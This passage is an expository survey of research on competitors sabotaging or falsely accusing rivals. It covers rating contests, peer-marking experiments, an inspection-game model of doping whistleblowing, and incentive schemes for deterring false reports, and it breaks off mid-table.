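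At Threadless, the most skilled designers were up to six percentage points more likely to give zero stars to another highly skilled designer when they were competing than when they weren't. Riedl and colleagues measured skill by the ratings of a designer's earlier entries. Weaker designers also marked down the strongest, though by less, and competitors were lenient towards those who posed no threat. Personal feuds do not explain this, because even designers with an existing rivalry treated each other differently when they were competing for the same prize.

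The abler designers sabotaged the most and were also the main targets. In the two-player model by Deutscher and co-authors, the weaker player is the one who sabotages. But in a contest with hundreds of entries, most entrants have little to gain from sabotaging the favourites because they would still be unlikely to win.

Employees at a professional service firm in China behaved in much the same way. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (2019) compares their ratings of colleagues with an objective measure of who had met the requirements for promotion. The employees, who numbered 432 according to Olckers and Walsh, underrated colleagues who had already met the requirements and overrated those who hadn't. This evidence is important because the employees had careers at stake and had to keep working together.

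Competitors also seem to notice when the rules change who their closest rival is. Olckers and Walsh describe an experiment by Leibbrandt and co-authors with 200 students in groups of two men and two women. The two best performers in each group received higher pay, and participants could underreport how many tasks the others had completed. When the rules reserved at least one of the higher payments for a woman, women underreported other women's work more, while men underreported men and women equally. The quota made the two women in each group direct competitors for the reserved place.

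The evidence on how the number of competitors affects sabotage is much less clear. In theory, sabotage should decline as the number of competitors grows, because the saboteur shares the gain with every other rival. The average Threadless contest had 407 entries, which should make an attack on any one of them nearly worthless, yet the leading designers attacked each other. Giving zero stars takes almost no effort, and far fewer than 407 entries had a real chance of winning. Harbring and Irlenbusch have varied the number of competitors in the laboratory, but Carpenter and colleagues point out that in nearly all such experiments, an act of sabotage lowers every rival's output at once, which makes them a poor test of this prediction.

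Even the modest bias at Threadless could make a report much less informative. Suppose neutral judges give zero stars to 30% of bad designs and 5% of good ones, so the likelihood ratio of a zero-star rating is 6. If a rival is six percentage points more likely to give zero stars to either kind of design, the figures become 36% and 11%, and the ratio falls to about 3.3. The rating is still evidence that the design is bad, but only about half as strong.

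### How competitors shade the truth

A completely selfish student in the envelope experiment would have reported that every rival had produced nothing. The sessions where peers' marks counted had five groups of eight students, so there were up to 280 reports, and only nine of them gave a rival a count of zero. Most students who lied told smaller lies.

Reviewers were more willing to be unfair about quality than about quantity, since an honest judge could plausibly have disagreed about quality. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that when the marks affected the outcome, a student who had produced exactly as much as the reviewer lost about 0.19 points on the 0-to-1 quality scale. The reviewer usually counted the same student's envelopes about right. This suggests that rivals are more likely to exaggerate a matter of judgement, such as whether a safety test was thorough enough, than to lie about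 a fact that is easy to check, such as whether a firm ran the test at all.

Bias can also help the person being judged. Olckers and Walsh summarise a field experiment by Hussam and co-authors, who asked entrepreneurs in India to rank five others by profitability. The rankings became substantially less accurate when they influenced who received a business grant, partly because the entrepreneurs ranked friends and relatives higher. An inspector should therefore expect competitors to protect some violators as well as accuse some innocent firms.

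Designers at Threadless used more of the rating scale when they were competing, giving some people more than they deserved and others less. Riedl and colleagues suggest that being kind to harmless competitors helped designers excuse their treatment of dangerous ones. This mixture makes bias harder to spot, because the average rating a designer gave would have looked fair or even lenient. For the same reason, an accuser's good record with other firms is weak evidence that an accusation against its main rival is honest.

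Some competitors are bad at manipulation. In an experiment by Stelmakh and co-authors that Olckers and Walsh describe, researchers encouraged 55 students to manipulate their rankings of each other. Many reversed the true order, which did not help them and, for a student near the bottom, could push up the closest rivals. Most found the best strategy after some practice and a few hints. Firms that deal with the same inspector for years would have plenty of time to learn.

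The setting also affects how much people sabotage each other. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's 2011 experiment, participants did less damage when the instructions called it "sabotage". Communication could also reduce sabotage when the participants and their employer agreed on fairly equal prizes and higher output. In *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy*, Leek and co-authors had seven to ten members of one research laboratory play an online game in which they solved problems and refereed each other's solutions. The players cooperated significantly more when everyone could see how the reviewers behaved, according to *The peer review game*, a later article on scientists' incentives. Since the players were colleagues, it's uncertain whether publicity would work as well among rival firms.

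### The damage to the contest

Riedl and colleagues estimated which designs would have ranked highest at Threadless without sabotage. The top-rated design would have been different in 12% of contests, and at least one of the top three in 48%. In close contests, these figures rose to 25% and 65%. Self-promotion was much more common but changed the top-rated design in only 1.4% of contests, probably because nearly everyone did it and the extra stars largely cancelled out.

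In the envelope experiment, the expectation of unfair treatment did more harm than the unfair marks themselves. The bonus raised output by about one envelope per student when peers' marks didn't count. When the marks did count, output was about 2.5 envelopes per student lower than that, which was less than students produced with no bonus. Only 60% of students in these sessions said they had expected the others to report their work correctly, compared with 88% in the experiment as a whole. The drop in output disappeared once Carpenter and colleagues accounted for this expectation, so they concluded that students had worked less because they expected others to misreport their work.

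The students who expected honesty also undercounted their rivals less. This could mean that trust encourages honest reporting, but the students stated their expectations only at the end of the session. A student who had just cheated might have claimed to expect cheating to feel better about it. The same problem weakens the explanation for the fall in output, though less seriously, because students who had worked less had no equally obvious reason to blame the others.

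Münster's model raised the possibility that able people would stay out of contests in which they expected to be the main victims. The Threadless data suggest the opposite. Designers who suffered one standard deviation more sabotage were about 16% less likely to enter the next contest if they were in the least skilled fifth, but about 12% more likely if they were in the most skilled fifth. Riedl and colleagues think the best designers found fierce competition engaging. Entering another T-shirt contest is cheap, however, and a firm might respond differently if it had to spend millions of dollars before its rivals could accuse it.

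A contest organiser may still do better with biased judges than without them. Olckers and Walsh note that studies of government aid found favouritism when community members helped choose the recipients, but also found that this could work better than having an outside committee decide from written applications. Neighbours know things about each other that a committee doesn't, and competitors may likewise know things about each other that an inspector doesn't.

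### From low marks to accusations

The stakes in most of these studies were tiny. The students with envelopes were competing for $25, and the online artists in Balietti and Riedl's experiment earned $3.80 on average. The results for larger prizes suggest that a contract worth $1 million would produce more bias, but a firm competing for it has more to lose if it gets caught lying. No experiment with students can show which effect would be stronger.

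Firms also make decisions differently from individuals. A student can mark down a rival in a moment of irritation, but a company's accusation would normally pass through managers and lawyers, who might stop a groundless complaint that began with a personal grudge. They might also be better than any student at judging when a complaint would benefit the company, and at making a weak one look convincing. The Chinese firm is the closest of these cases to business life, but individual employees still gave the marks there.

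Sabotage is also hard to measure, even with 38 million ratings. Riedl and colleagues could show that competitors gave too many zero-star ratings to strong rivals as a group, but not that any particular rating was dishonest, because some designs deserve zero stars and some critics are harsh with everyone. An inspector with a single letter from one competitor has much weaker evidence, because there are no neutral judgements to compare it with. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2005) said in *Incentives in Tournaments with Endogenous Prize Selection* that they used a laboratory because sabotage is difficult to observe in real organisations.

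These studies differ from a reporting channel mainly in their rules. The organisers asked everyone for a judgement, so the results don't show when competitors would prefer to keep quiet. In the main studies of biased judgement, nobody checked a suspicious mark before it took effect, and nobody lost anything for giving one. They therefore measure how far people will go when a false report has almost no consequences for the person making it. Olckers and Walsh mention one experiment that comes closer to accusation, in which Bao and co-authors let suspects in a simulated crime nominate another suspect. Among 300 students, this reduced the overall amount of crime, even though the suspects had an obvious interest in shifting the blame.

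## Getting a losing athlete to report a cheating winner

In most of those experiments, a contestant who gave a rival an unfair mark lost nothing by it. An inspector can change this by paying for correct accusations and fining people for wrong ones. Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher designed such a scheme to reduce doping in sport in *On Cheating and Whistle-Blowing* (2003), published in its final version as *On cheating, doping and whistleblowing* (2008). They did not claim that any sport handles reports this way.

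Unlike the inspector, the loser of a contest knows whether he or she doped, and the scheme relies on this knowledge. The inspector is mainly interested in the winner, but if doping is powerful enough, an athlete who doped and still lost can infer that the winner doped too.

### The contest without reports

Two equally good athletes compete for a prize worth 1, and each decides in secret whether to dope. If both dope or neither does, each wins half the time. If only one dopes, that athlete always wins. An inspector sees who won and can test the winner at a cost of *k*. Catching a doped winner is worth 1 to the inspector. A winner who fails the test loses the prize and also suffers a penalty *P*, such as a ban. In this example, *k* is 0.36 and *P* is 9, so the penalty is nine times the value of the prize.

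Doping raises an athlete's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, from 50% to 100% against a clean rival and from zero to 50% against a doped one. Without tests, both athletes would therefore dope. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2014) note that theorists often model doping among athletes as a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating is each player's best choice whatever the other does, and switch to an inspection game when they add an organisation that decides on tests.

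With an inspector, the outcome is a mixed strategy, as it was for Alder and Birch:

- The inspector breaks even on a test if the winner has a 36% chance of being doped. The winner is clean only if both athletes were clean, so if each dopes with probability *d*, this means (1 − *d*)² = 0.64, and *d* is 20%.
- An athlete breaks even on doping if the expected punishment equals the gain of half a prize. Getting caught costs a winner 10 (the prize and the penalty), so the chance of winning and then getting caught has to be 5%. A doped athlete wins 90% of the time when the rival dopes 20% of the time, so the inspector tests 5.6% of winners.

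A harsher penalty reduces testing but not doping, just as doubling the fine did for Alder and Birch. If *P* rises from 9 to 19, the inspector cuts testing from 5.6% to 2.8% of winners, and the doping rate stays at 20%.

This result requires a penalty that brings the inspector no money, such as a ban. If the inspector keeps the fines, a higher fine makes testing more profitable, so doping has to fall further before testing stops being worthwhile for the inspector.

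The theory also requires people to think several steps ahead. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, points out that many field studies failed to find less crime where punishment was harsher, which the inspectors' response could explain. But a laboratory study by Rauhut and Junker (2009) reached the conclusion in its title, *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. If real athletes react to a longer ban without considering how the inspector will respond, ordinary testing works better than the theory suggests, and a reporting scheme adds less.

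### Asking the loser

The inspector now asks the loser about the winner before deciding whether to test. The loser can answer "the winner is doped" or "I don't know". An accuser receives a reward *R* if a test confirms the accusation and pays a penalty *F* if the test clears the winner. A loser who answers "I don't know" neither receives nor pays anything. In this example, *R* is 0.1, a tenth of the prize.

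Berentsen and colleagues want doped losers to accuse the winner, clean losers to say they don't know, and the inspector to test only after an accusation. This would be a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which competitors with different information send different messages.

The first thing to work out is the doping rate, because everyone's beliefs depend on it. Doping still adds half a prize to an athlete's expected winnings. A doped winner now gets caught only if the loser was doped too, so an athlete who dopes has a *d*/2 chance of beating a doped rival and losing 1 + *P*. The athlete has the same chance of losing to a doped rival and collecting the reward. Doping breaks even when

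½ = (*d*/2) × (1 + *P* − *R*), which gives *d* = 1/(1 + *P* − *R*)

With a penalty of 9 and a reward of 0.1, *d* is 1/9.9, or 10.1%.

A doped loser knows the winner was doped, because a clean athlete never beats a doped one in this model. Accusing brings a sure 0.1, and saying "I don't know" brings nothing, so the loser accuses.

A clean loser has to guess. A doped rival (10.1% of rivals) always beats a clean athlete, while a clean rival (89.9%) does so half the time. The clean loser therefore puts the chance that the winner was doped at 0.101/(0.101 + 0.4495), which is about 18%. An accusation would earn the reward 18% of the time and cost *F* the other 82%, so it loses money if *F* is more than about 0.022. For athletes of unequal ability, with σ as the favourite's chance of winning when both are clean or both doped, the condition is

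*F* > *R*/((1 − σ)*P* − σ*R*)

(The main text of the 2003 version has a plus sign in the denominator by mistake, but the appendix has the correct minus.)

The inspector gains from testing an accused winner because the test is sure to catch a doper. The catch is worth 1, while the test costs 0.36 and the reward costs 0.1. If the loser says "I don't know", the inspector, like the clean loser, puts the chance that the winner is doped at 18%. This is below the 36% at which testing breaks even, so the inspector doesn't test.

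A penalty of 0.022 would therefore be enough to keep clean losers from guessing. Berentsen and colleagues nevertheless require the penalty, *F*, to exceed the cost of a test, 0.36. The accuser pays *F* to the inspector if the accused winner turns out to be clean, so the inspector makes money on that test when *F* is above 0.36. The inspector will then test every accused winner, regardless of who made the accusation. This rules out an outcome in which the inspector ignores accusations and losers have no reason to make truthful ones.

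It also rules out an outcome in which every loser accuses, because the inspector would then test every winner, nobody would dope, and every accuser would pay the penalty. Berentsen and colleagues prove that the outcome they want is the only equilibrium under their conditions.

### How much reports reduce doping

An athlete who dopes has about a 5% chance of winning and then getting caught, with or without reports, because that is the risk that cancels the gain from doping. Without reports, this risk comes from the inspector's random tests. With reports, it comes from other doped athletes, who will report a doped winner if they lose. A longer ban means that a smaller risk is enough to cancel the gain, so fewer athletes dope under the reporting scheme, while without it the inspector tests less and doping doesn't fall.

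The table shows both rates for several penalties, with the test cost and reward unchanged.

| Penalty *P* | Doping per athlete, no reports | Doping per athlete, with reports | Contests with a test, no reports | Contests with a test, with reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | Scheme fails | 13.9% | – |
| 3.8 | 20% | 21.3% | 11.6% | 4.5% |
| 4.1 | 20% | 20% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 9 | 20% | 10.1% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
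| 19 | 20% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

If the penalty is below about 3.7, doping is so common that the inspector would want to test winners even when the loser says "I don't know", and the scheme breaks down. Between 3.7 and 4.1, doped losers report doped winners and the inspector acts on the reports, as intended, but there is slightly more doping than if nobody had asked the losers. An organiser who judged the scheme by the accuracy of its reports would miss the increase.

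A penalty of 9 benefits both the athletes and the inspector. An athlete's expected payoff, after penalties and rewards, rises from 0.40 to 0.45 of a prize. The inspector, who broke even without reports, now makes a profit of about 0.006 per contest. Berentsen and colleagues infer that athletes would have no reason to agree in advance to withhold what they know, since both do better under the scheme. Their analysis leaves out the interests of spectators and sponsors, who might care more about undetected doping.

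### Only cheats report cheats

In this scheme, only losers who also cheated accuse the winner. An honest loser suspects the winner but isn't sure enough to risk the penalty, so an athlete who dopes against a clean rival wins and never faces a test. The next table shows the results of 1,000 contests with the penalty at 9.

| | No reports | With reports |
|---|---|---|
| Both athletes clean | 640 | 808 |
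| One athlete doped | 320 | 182 |
| Both athletes doped | 40 | 10 |
| Winners tested | 56 | 10 |
| Doped winners caught after beating a clean rival | 18 | 0 |
| Doped winners caught after beating a doped rival | 2 | 10 |

Honest athletes lose to a cheat much less often under the scheme (182 times instead of 320), but those who do lose get no redress. Without reports, the inspector caught 18 of the 320 cheats who had beaten an honest rival.

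In this model, nobody accuses a clean winner, so an accusation proves that the winner doped. The inspector learns almost nothing from the absence of an accusation. Winners are doped in 18.4% of contests without one, compared with 19.2% of all contests, because only about one doped winner in 19 beats somebody who is able to report it. An inspector who receives ten accurate reports and 990 answers of "I don't know" would therefore be wrong to conclude that only ten winners cheated.

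Berentsen and colleagues think the same logic could apply to public contracts that firms compete for by bribing officials. A firm that paid a bribe and still lost the contract has good reason to think that the winner paid one too. Under ordinary rules, the loser could not go to the authorities, and an honest bidder would have nothing definite to tell them.

When the only clue is the result of the contest, an honest competitor can't be sure that a rival cheated. But an honest firm can buy a rival's product and test it, so it can be sure of a violation without having committed one. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* examines this case, in which firms look for violations of safety and environmental standards to get rivals' products blocked from sale. It finds, however, that a regulator's own tests crowd out testing by competitors and can make firms comply less.

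### When one athlete is better

Suppose that one athlete would win a clean contest 75% of the time. Without reports, this favourite dopes more often than the underdog. If both doped equally often, a win by the underdog would be more suspicious, and the inspector would test only underdogs. The inspector is willing to test each of them some of the time only if the favourite dopes more often. The inspector still tests winning underdogs more often than winning favourites, because doping raises an underdog's chance of winning by a larger proportion.

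| | Favourite | Underdog |
|---|---|---|
| Doping, no reports | 27.8% | 11.4% |
| Doping, with reports | 25.6% | 3.6% |
| Chance of a test after winning, no reports | 3.2% | 7.7% |

Reports have much less effect on the favourite. When both athletes are doped, the favourite wins three times out of four. A doped underdog gets caught only after beating a doped favourite, so the favourite has to dope quite often to keep the underdog from doping. Because a doped favourite usually beats a doped underdog, a small amount of doping by underdogs is enough to limit doping by favourites.

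The penalty must now exceed 8.1, instead of 4.1, before the favourite dopes less than without reports. Without reports, doping leaves the favourite's chance of winning at 75%. Reports raise it to 79%, because the underdog gives up most of their doping. The underdog's expected payoff still improves a little, since both athletes dope less.

Berentsen and colleagues assume that the rules must be the same for everyone, so an organiser who wants a harsher penalty for favourites cannot impose one. The favourite deserves more suspicion in their model because favourites cheat more, whereas in the sabotage models the strongest competitor is expected to receive the most accusations, guilty or not.

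### When a clean athlete can beat a doped one

Few drugs guarantee victory. In the 2004 version, a doped athlete does not always beat an equally good clean one. This extension changes the scheme more than any other, because a doped loser can no longer be sure that the winner also doped.

If doping wins 90% of the time against a clean rival, the doping rate without reports is about 22%. In the reporting scheme with a penalty of 9, athletes would dope only about 8% of the time, and most winners would be clean. A doped loser would then estimate about a 30% chance that the winner was doped. This is below the inspector's break-even point of 36%, so an accusation would no longer justify a test, and the scheme would fail.

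The scheme fails because the penalty for doping is too high. Harsh punishment makes doping so rare that even a doped loser should assume the winner was clean. Berentsen and colleagues show that the scheme can still work with suitable penalties and rewards. A clean loser must think the probability that the winner doped is below the inspector's break-even point, and a doped loser must think it is above that point. With a reward of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.056 for a refuted report, this holds only if *P* is between about 2.4 and 6.9.

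The penalty for a refuted report also has to be much smaller than before, because a doped loser who is only 39% sure of being right would not risk a penalty of 0.36 to gain 0.1. At a penalty of 6 for doping, the scheme cuts the doping rate from 22% to 11% and the share of contests with a test from 7.0% to 3.3%, but 61% of the accused winners are innocent. The inspector still benefits overall, because the gain from true reports exceeds the loss from false ones. Clean winners lose nothing from a test in the model, but they might in a business where an investigation alone can scare off a customer.

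With this change, no penalty is large enough to reduce cheating almost to zero. When doping wins 90% of the time, the scheme cannot bring the doping rate below about 10%, because accusations would stop being credible. If doping wins only 70% of the time, the limit is about 25%, compared with 28% without reports, so asking the loser hardly helps.

Alder and Birch are in an even worse position. Skipping the safety test raised a firm's chance of winning only from 50% to 60%. If one rival in ten skips the test, a losing firm should put the chance that the winner skipped it at 12.2% if the loser skipped it too, and 11.8% if the loser ran it. When cheating gives only a small advantage, a cheat learns almost nothing more from losing than an honest firm does, and no combination of rewards and penalties can extract information that the loser doesn't have.

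Having more competitors could make up for some of this. Berentsen and colleagues suggest that with several losers, the inspector might test the winner only if two or more of them accuse, but they don't work out the details. They proved that the outcome they wanted was the only equilibrium in the original model, but they didn't prove this for doping that is less than fully effective, so other equilibria may exist in that case.

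### When tests make mistakes

If a doped winner passes the test, the athlete who truthfully reported the doping is penalised for a refuted report. With a reward of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.36, a doped loser who is certain of the winner's guilt will stay silent unless the test detects at least 78% of doped athletes. If the test detects only half, the loser will report only if the reward exceeds 0.36.

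Real tests may fall well short of this. Mary Immaculate College's *WIN-DOP*, a European project on whistleblowing in sport, reports that 1–2% of athletes fail a doping test each year, while in some studies over 50% admit to doping. An athlete may use a drug months before giving a sample, so the comparison doesn't measure the accuracy of a laboratory test. But an accuser would be risking money on the whole process, including when the sample is taken.

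Tests can also wrongly identify a clean athlete as doped. This gives clean losers more reason to accuse the winner, since a false positive would earn them the reward. It also gives the inspector more reason to test winners whom nobody has accused, because Berentsen and colleagues assume that the inspector benefits from every positive result, even a false one. Under that assumption, a test with fewer false positives leads to more doping in the game without reports, because the inspector gains less from testing.

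Kirstein (2009), in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring*, makes a more attractive assumption about the inspector, who gets a free but imperfect test result for a single athlete and decides whether to punish, gaining from a correct punishment and losing from a wrongful one. Doping still cannot disappear. If every athlete were clean, every positive result would be false, so an inspector who cared about justice would ignore positive results, and athletes would start to dope.

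The game has three equilibria. Suppose that the test clears 95% of clean athletes and 20% of doped ones, and that the inspector dislikes a wrongful punishment as much as it values a correct one:

- In the "lenient" equilibrium, the inspector punishes only some of the athletes who fail the test, and 94% of athletes stay clean.
- In the "draconian" equilibrium, the inspector punishes everyone who fails and some of those who pass, and only 17% stay clean.
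- In the "tyrannic" equilibrium, the inspector punishes everyone, so nobody has a reason to stay clean.

A better test increases compliance in the lenient equilibrium and reduces it in the draconian one. A higher penalty doesn't change compliance in any equilibrium. Kirstein's *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Enforcement* (2014), the published version, recommends a legal framework that steers the inspector away from the two harsher equilibria. But a greater dislike of wrongful punishment can reduce compliance. If the inspector considers a wrongful punishment ten times as bad as a correct one is good, compliance in the lenient equilibrium falls from 94% to 62%.

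Kirstein objects that Berentsen and colleagues give little attention to imperfect tests (the 2004 version deals with them, but only as an extension). Kirstein's own model leaves out the rival. Combining the two ideas suggests that an accusation could also help the inspector interpret a positive test. If 1% of athletes are doped, someone who fails the same test has a 14% chance of being guilty. If an accusation has already raised the inspector's estimate to 50%, a positive result raises it to 94%. This works only if the accuser has evidence other than the result of that test.

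In some contests, the inspector can examine how the competitor played. In *Strategic Testing in Games*, Korakitis and Tzamos begin with world chess champion Magnus Carlsen's 2022 accusation that Hans Niemann had cheated. They propose a test for which the organiser chooses an acceptable rate of accusations. A player who passes can win little more than honest play would be expected to win. The test doesn't depend on what the loser knows or did, so it could protect honest losers as well as doped ones.

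### Immunity for the accuser

A loser who accuses the winner also confesses to doping, because the inspector knows that only doped losers accuse. Berentsen and colleagues assume that the inspector ignores the confession and pays the loser the reward. This goes beyond ordinary leniency, which only reduces the punishment of a violator who comes forward.

The scheme is very sensitive to this promise. If an accuser faced the usual penalty of 9, even a 1.1% chance of receiving it would cancel out a reward of 0.1. Doped losers would then say "I don't know" like everyone else. An inspector could raise the reward from 0.1 to 0.6 with little loss of deterrence, since the doping rate would rise only from 10.1% to 10.6%. But even the larger reward would not be enough for an accuser who thought there was a 7% chance of punishment. A sports federation that reserved the right to prosecute accusers "in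 serious cases" could easily receive no reports.

Many people would also object to paying a cheat for losing while the honest loser gets nothing. Berentsen and colleagues briefly considered asking the winner as well, since a clean winner knows that the loser was clean. A winner who wasn't accused could get a small reward for vouching for the loser, which would make winning honestly more attractive. They thought this might reduce both doping and testing, but didn't model it.

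The accuser also does not inherit the prize in the model. If the accuser did, a confirmed accusation would be worth 1.1 instead of 0.1, and a clean loser would be much more tempted to guess. The penalty needed to prevent guessing would rise from 0.022 to about 0.28, still less than the 0.36 that the model already requires. The scheme would therefore still work in this example, although the doping rate would rise to 11.2%.

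### Doing without reports

Reports are one response to expensive tests, and another is to make tests cheaper. Elaad and Jelnov (2018), in *Cheating in a contest with strategic inspection*, also studied two athletes and an inspector. In their model, the rates of cheating and testing both fall as tests become cheaper. The inspector tests less often because there is less cheating to find.

The game without reports behaves the same way. If the cost of a test falls from 0.36 to 0.19, the doping rate falls from 20% to 10%, about the same as with the reporting scheme. Adding reports at that point saves money by cutting the share of contests with a test from 5.3% to 1.0%, but it doesn't reduce doping any further, and it requires rewards and immunity for cheats. If the cost of a test falls below about 0.18, the inspector would also test unaccused winners, and the scheme breaks down. The scheme is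 therefore most useful where tests are expensive.

An inspector who could make a binding promise would do even better. With a penalty of 9, a promise to test just over 10% of winners would make doping unprofitable whatever the other athlete did, so nobody would dope. *Recursive Inspection Games (2014)* calls this kind of commitment "inspector leadership" and notes that it increases the inspector's payoff.

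Berentsen and colleagues doubt that an inspector could keep such a promise. Once doping had stopped, the inspector would find it difficult to justify spending money on tests that everybody knew would come back clean. Kirstein mentions a possible solution from research on tax audits, in which a government hands the job to an independent authority. An authority with a fixed budget and a legal duty to test could keep testing even when it found no doping.

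All these models assume that the inspector wants to catch cheats. A federation that expects a scandal to drive away sponsors may prefer not to know, and then it won't act on an accusation, however reliable. In Berentsen and colleagues' model, the inspector can be induced to test because false accusers pay more than the test costs, but this doesn't help if the federation would lose more than it gained by catching the winner.

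### More than one contest

Athletes in the model meet once, and the accuser leaves with the reward. In a sport with a regular season, the inspector would remember who had accused whom. A loser who reports the winner in May has admitted to doping, so the inspector would have strong reason to test that athlete after a victory in June. Immunity for the past doping doesn't remove this risk, so an athlete who intends to go on doping may need a much larger reward to speak up. Athletes who expect to meet again also have more reason to protect each other.

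Doping rates may not stabilise. Berentsen and Lengwiler's *Fraudulent Accounting and Other Doping Games* models populations of players with different abilities, in which more successful behaviour spreads over time. Under some conditions, waves of doping alternate with periods of clean sport. A reporting scheme would be hard to run in such a sport if doping doesn't guarantee a win. The inspector would have to know which part of the cycle the sport was in, because a doped loser's accusation is good evidence during a wave of doping but poor evidence afterwards.

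## Deterring false accusations and weighing those that are made

The doping scheme gets truthful accusations from losers who also cheated. Most competitors who accuse a rival are in a different position, since they may have broken no rules themselves and their evidence may range from a signed document to a rumour. How much an inspector can learn from their accusations depends largely on what they would lose if they were wrong.

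Suppose sending a letter costs Birch nothing and the inspector can't check what it says. If the inspector believed such letters, Birch would send one whether or not Alder had skipped the safety test, so the inspector should ignore them. Economists call costless, unverifiable messages "cheap talk", and an outcome in which the receiver ignores them a "babbling equilibrium". A more detailed or indignant letter wouldn't help, because Birch could write the same letter about an innocent rival.

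To learn anything from Birch's letters, the inspector needs to be able to check at least some of them, and what happens to Birch has to depend on the result.

### How sure an accuser has to be

A simple formula illustrates this. Let *q* be Birch's belief that Alder committed a violation, as a probability. Let *H* be what Birch gains from the investigation itself, whatever it finds, for example because Alder's managers are busy with inspectors when they should be preparing their bid. Let *G* be the further gain if the check confirms the violation, and *F* the penalty if the check refutes the report. If checks are always right, a report is worth on average

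*H* + *qG* − (1 − *q*)*F*

Silence is worth nothing, so Birch reports when

*q* > (*F* − *H*)/(*G* + *F*)

Suppose the investigation alone raises Birch's chance of winning the $1 million contract by two percentage points, and a confirmed violation raises it by ten more. In units of $10,000, *H* is 2 and *G* is 10. If *F* is also 2, the threshold is zero, and Birch will accuse Alder on the slightest suspicion. If *F* is 8, the threshold is 6/18, so Birch will accuse Alder only if it thinks a violation is at least one-third likely.

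A penalty smaller than *H* does not deter false reports. An investigation is worth $20,000 to Birch, so Birch would still gain $5,000 after paying a $15,000 fine for a refuted report. The table shows how the threshold depends on both amounts, with *G* at $100,000.

| Penalty for a refuted report | Investigation worth nothing to the accuser | Worth $20,000 | Worth $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 17% | Always accuses | Always accuses |
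| $50,000 | 33% | 20% | Always accuses |
| $80,000 | 44% | 33% | 11% |
| $200,000 | 67% | 60% | 47% |

Publicity makes the problem worse. If Birch sends a copy of its letter to a newspaper, the accusation harms Alder whether or not the inspector checks it. If the inspector then checks only one accusation in four, the $80,000 penalty costs a false accuser $20,000 on average, which is no more than the accusation is worth, so Birch will always accuse. The penalty would have to be $170,000 to restore the one-third threshold.

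### How much the inspector learns

Suppose Birch sometimes finds a sign that Alder skipped the test, such as a testing laboratory with no record of Alder's booking. Birch finds such a sign in 60% of violations, and in 5% of clean cases because of a clerical error or a misunderstanding. As before, 10% of firms skip the test.

Among 1,000 firms, 100 are violators, and rivals find signs of a violation at 60 of them. Rivals also find such signs at 45 of the 900 clean firms. If rivals report whenever they find a sign, 60 of the 105 reports are correct, so a report raises the inspector's belief in a violation from 10% to about 57%. Silence lowers it to about 4.5%, because 40 of the 895 unaccused firms are violators. A violator is 12 times as likely to be reported as a clean firm, so the likelihood ratio of a report is 12.

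Birch's own belief is also 57% when it finds a sign and 4.5% when it doesn't. Any threshold between these two figures will make Birch accuse Alder if it finds a sign and only then. With *G* and *H* as before, this means a penalty between about $26,000 and $180,000. Birch accuses Alder with or without a sign if the penalty is lower, and never does if it is higher. Either way, the inspector's belief stays at 10%. The inspector needs a rough idea of what an investigation is worth to the accuser, but doesn't need to choose the penalty precisely.

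In this example, 43% of the accused firms are innocent even with a well-chosen penalty, though nobody has lied. An inspector who took refuted reports as proof of malice would therefore be wrong every time.

### Rewards, and courts that make mistakes

Checks are often wrong, and an authority may want to pay people for reporting. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, studied both complications in a model of a firm and an employee who knows whether the firm has broken the law. The employee can take the firm to court, truthfully or not. A conviction earns the employee a reward and an acquittal brings a sanction. The employee will therefore file a case if

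odds of winning > sanction/reward

Suppose the court convicts 80% of guilty firms and 10% of innocent ones. The odds of winning are then 4 to 1 with a true accusation and 1 to 9 with a false one. If the reward is $100,000, any sanction between about $11,000 and $400,000 produces true accusations and no false ones. With a smaller sanction, the employee accuses every firm, and with a larger one, the employee accuses none. A sanction equal to the reward always works if the court is right more than half the time about both guilty and innocent firms.

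The range of sanctions that work is narrower when the court is less accurate. If it convicts 60% of guilty firms and 40% of innocent ones, the sanction has to be between about $67,000 and $150,000. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that reward schemes aren't viable in countries with imprecise courts.

False accusations also give firms less reason to obey the law, because obeying no longer keeps them out of court. With the worse court and a fine of $500,000, a firm that faces only true accusations will break the law if it stands to gain more than $300,000. If employees accuse every firm, breaking the law raises the chance of conviction only from 40% to 60%, so a firm will break the law if it stands to gain more than $100,000.

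A court might respond to paid accusers by demanding stronger evidence. This protects innocent firms, but it also makes true accusations more likely to fail, so a court that demands too much evidence can go from receiving many accusations to receiving none. In the model, greater accuracy is the only change that always helps, because it makes true accusations more likely to succeed and false ones less likely.

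When the accuser is a competitor, much of its reward comes from the market. Birch gains if Alder loses the contract, even if the inspector offers nothing, so the inspector has to set the sanction for a false accusation to match a gain it doesn't control. Buccirossi and colleagues argue that large rewards require criminal sanctions, because an employee who lies may be too poor to pay a large fine. A company can usually pay more, so fines may work better against rivals than against employees.

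The United States has a lot of experience with rewarding whistleblowers. Its Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10–30% of the penalties in large cases. FREE Policy Briefs reports that only a few anecdotal cases of malicious or false reporting are known and that fraudulent reports don't appear to have been a major problem there. This is encouraging evidence about deliberate fabrication, but weaker evidence about guesses, which are much harder to expose. Many of these informants are also employees, who, unlike rivals, don't gain customers when the accused firm gets into trouble.

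### When a report brings its own benefit

Many laws bar employers from dismissing employees who report misconduct. An incompetent employee may therefore want to report an innocent employer to avoid being fired. If protection begins with the report, it is part of *H* in the formula above, because the employee has it whatever an investigation finds. If it depends on a confirmed violation, it is part of *G*.

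Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested the difference with 600 people, nearly all students, at the University of Hamburg. Participants played 30 rounds in changing groups of four. In each round, an employer could break a rule for profit, which harmed a third player. An employee decided whether to report the employer, and a prosecutor who saw only the report decided whether to pay for an investigation. The employer could then dismiss the employee. Half of the employees were less productive than a replacement, so their employers had good reason to dismiss them. False reports carried no penalty.

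The table compares a version without protection to one in which any report protected the employee.

| | No protection | Protection for any report |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported misbehaviour | 76% | 97% |
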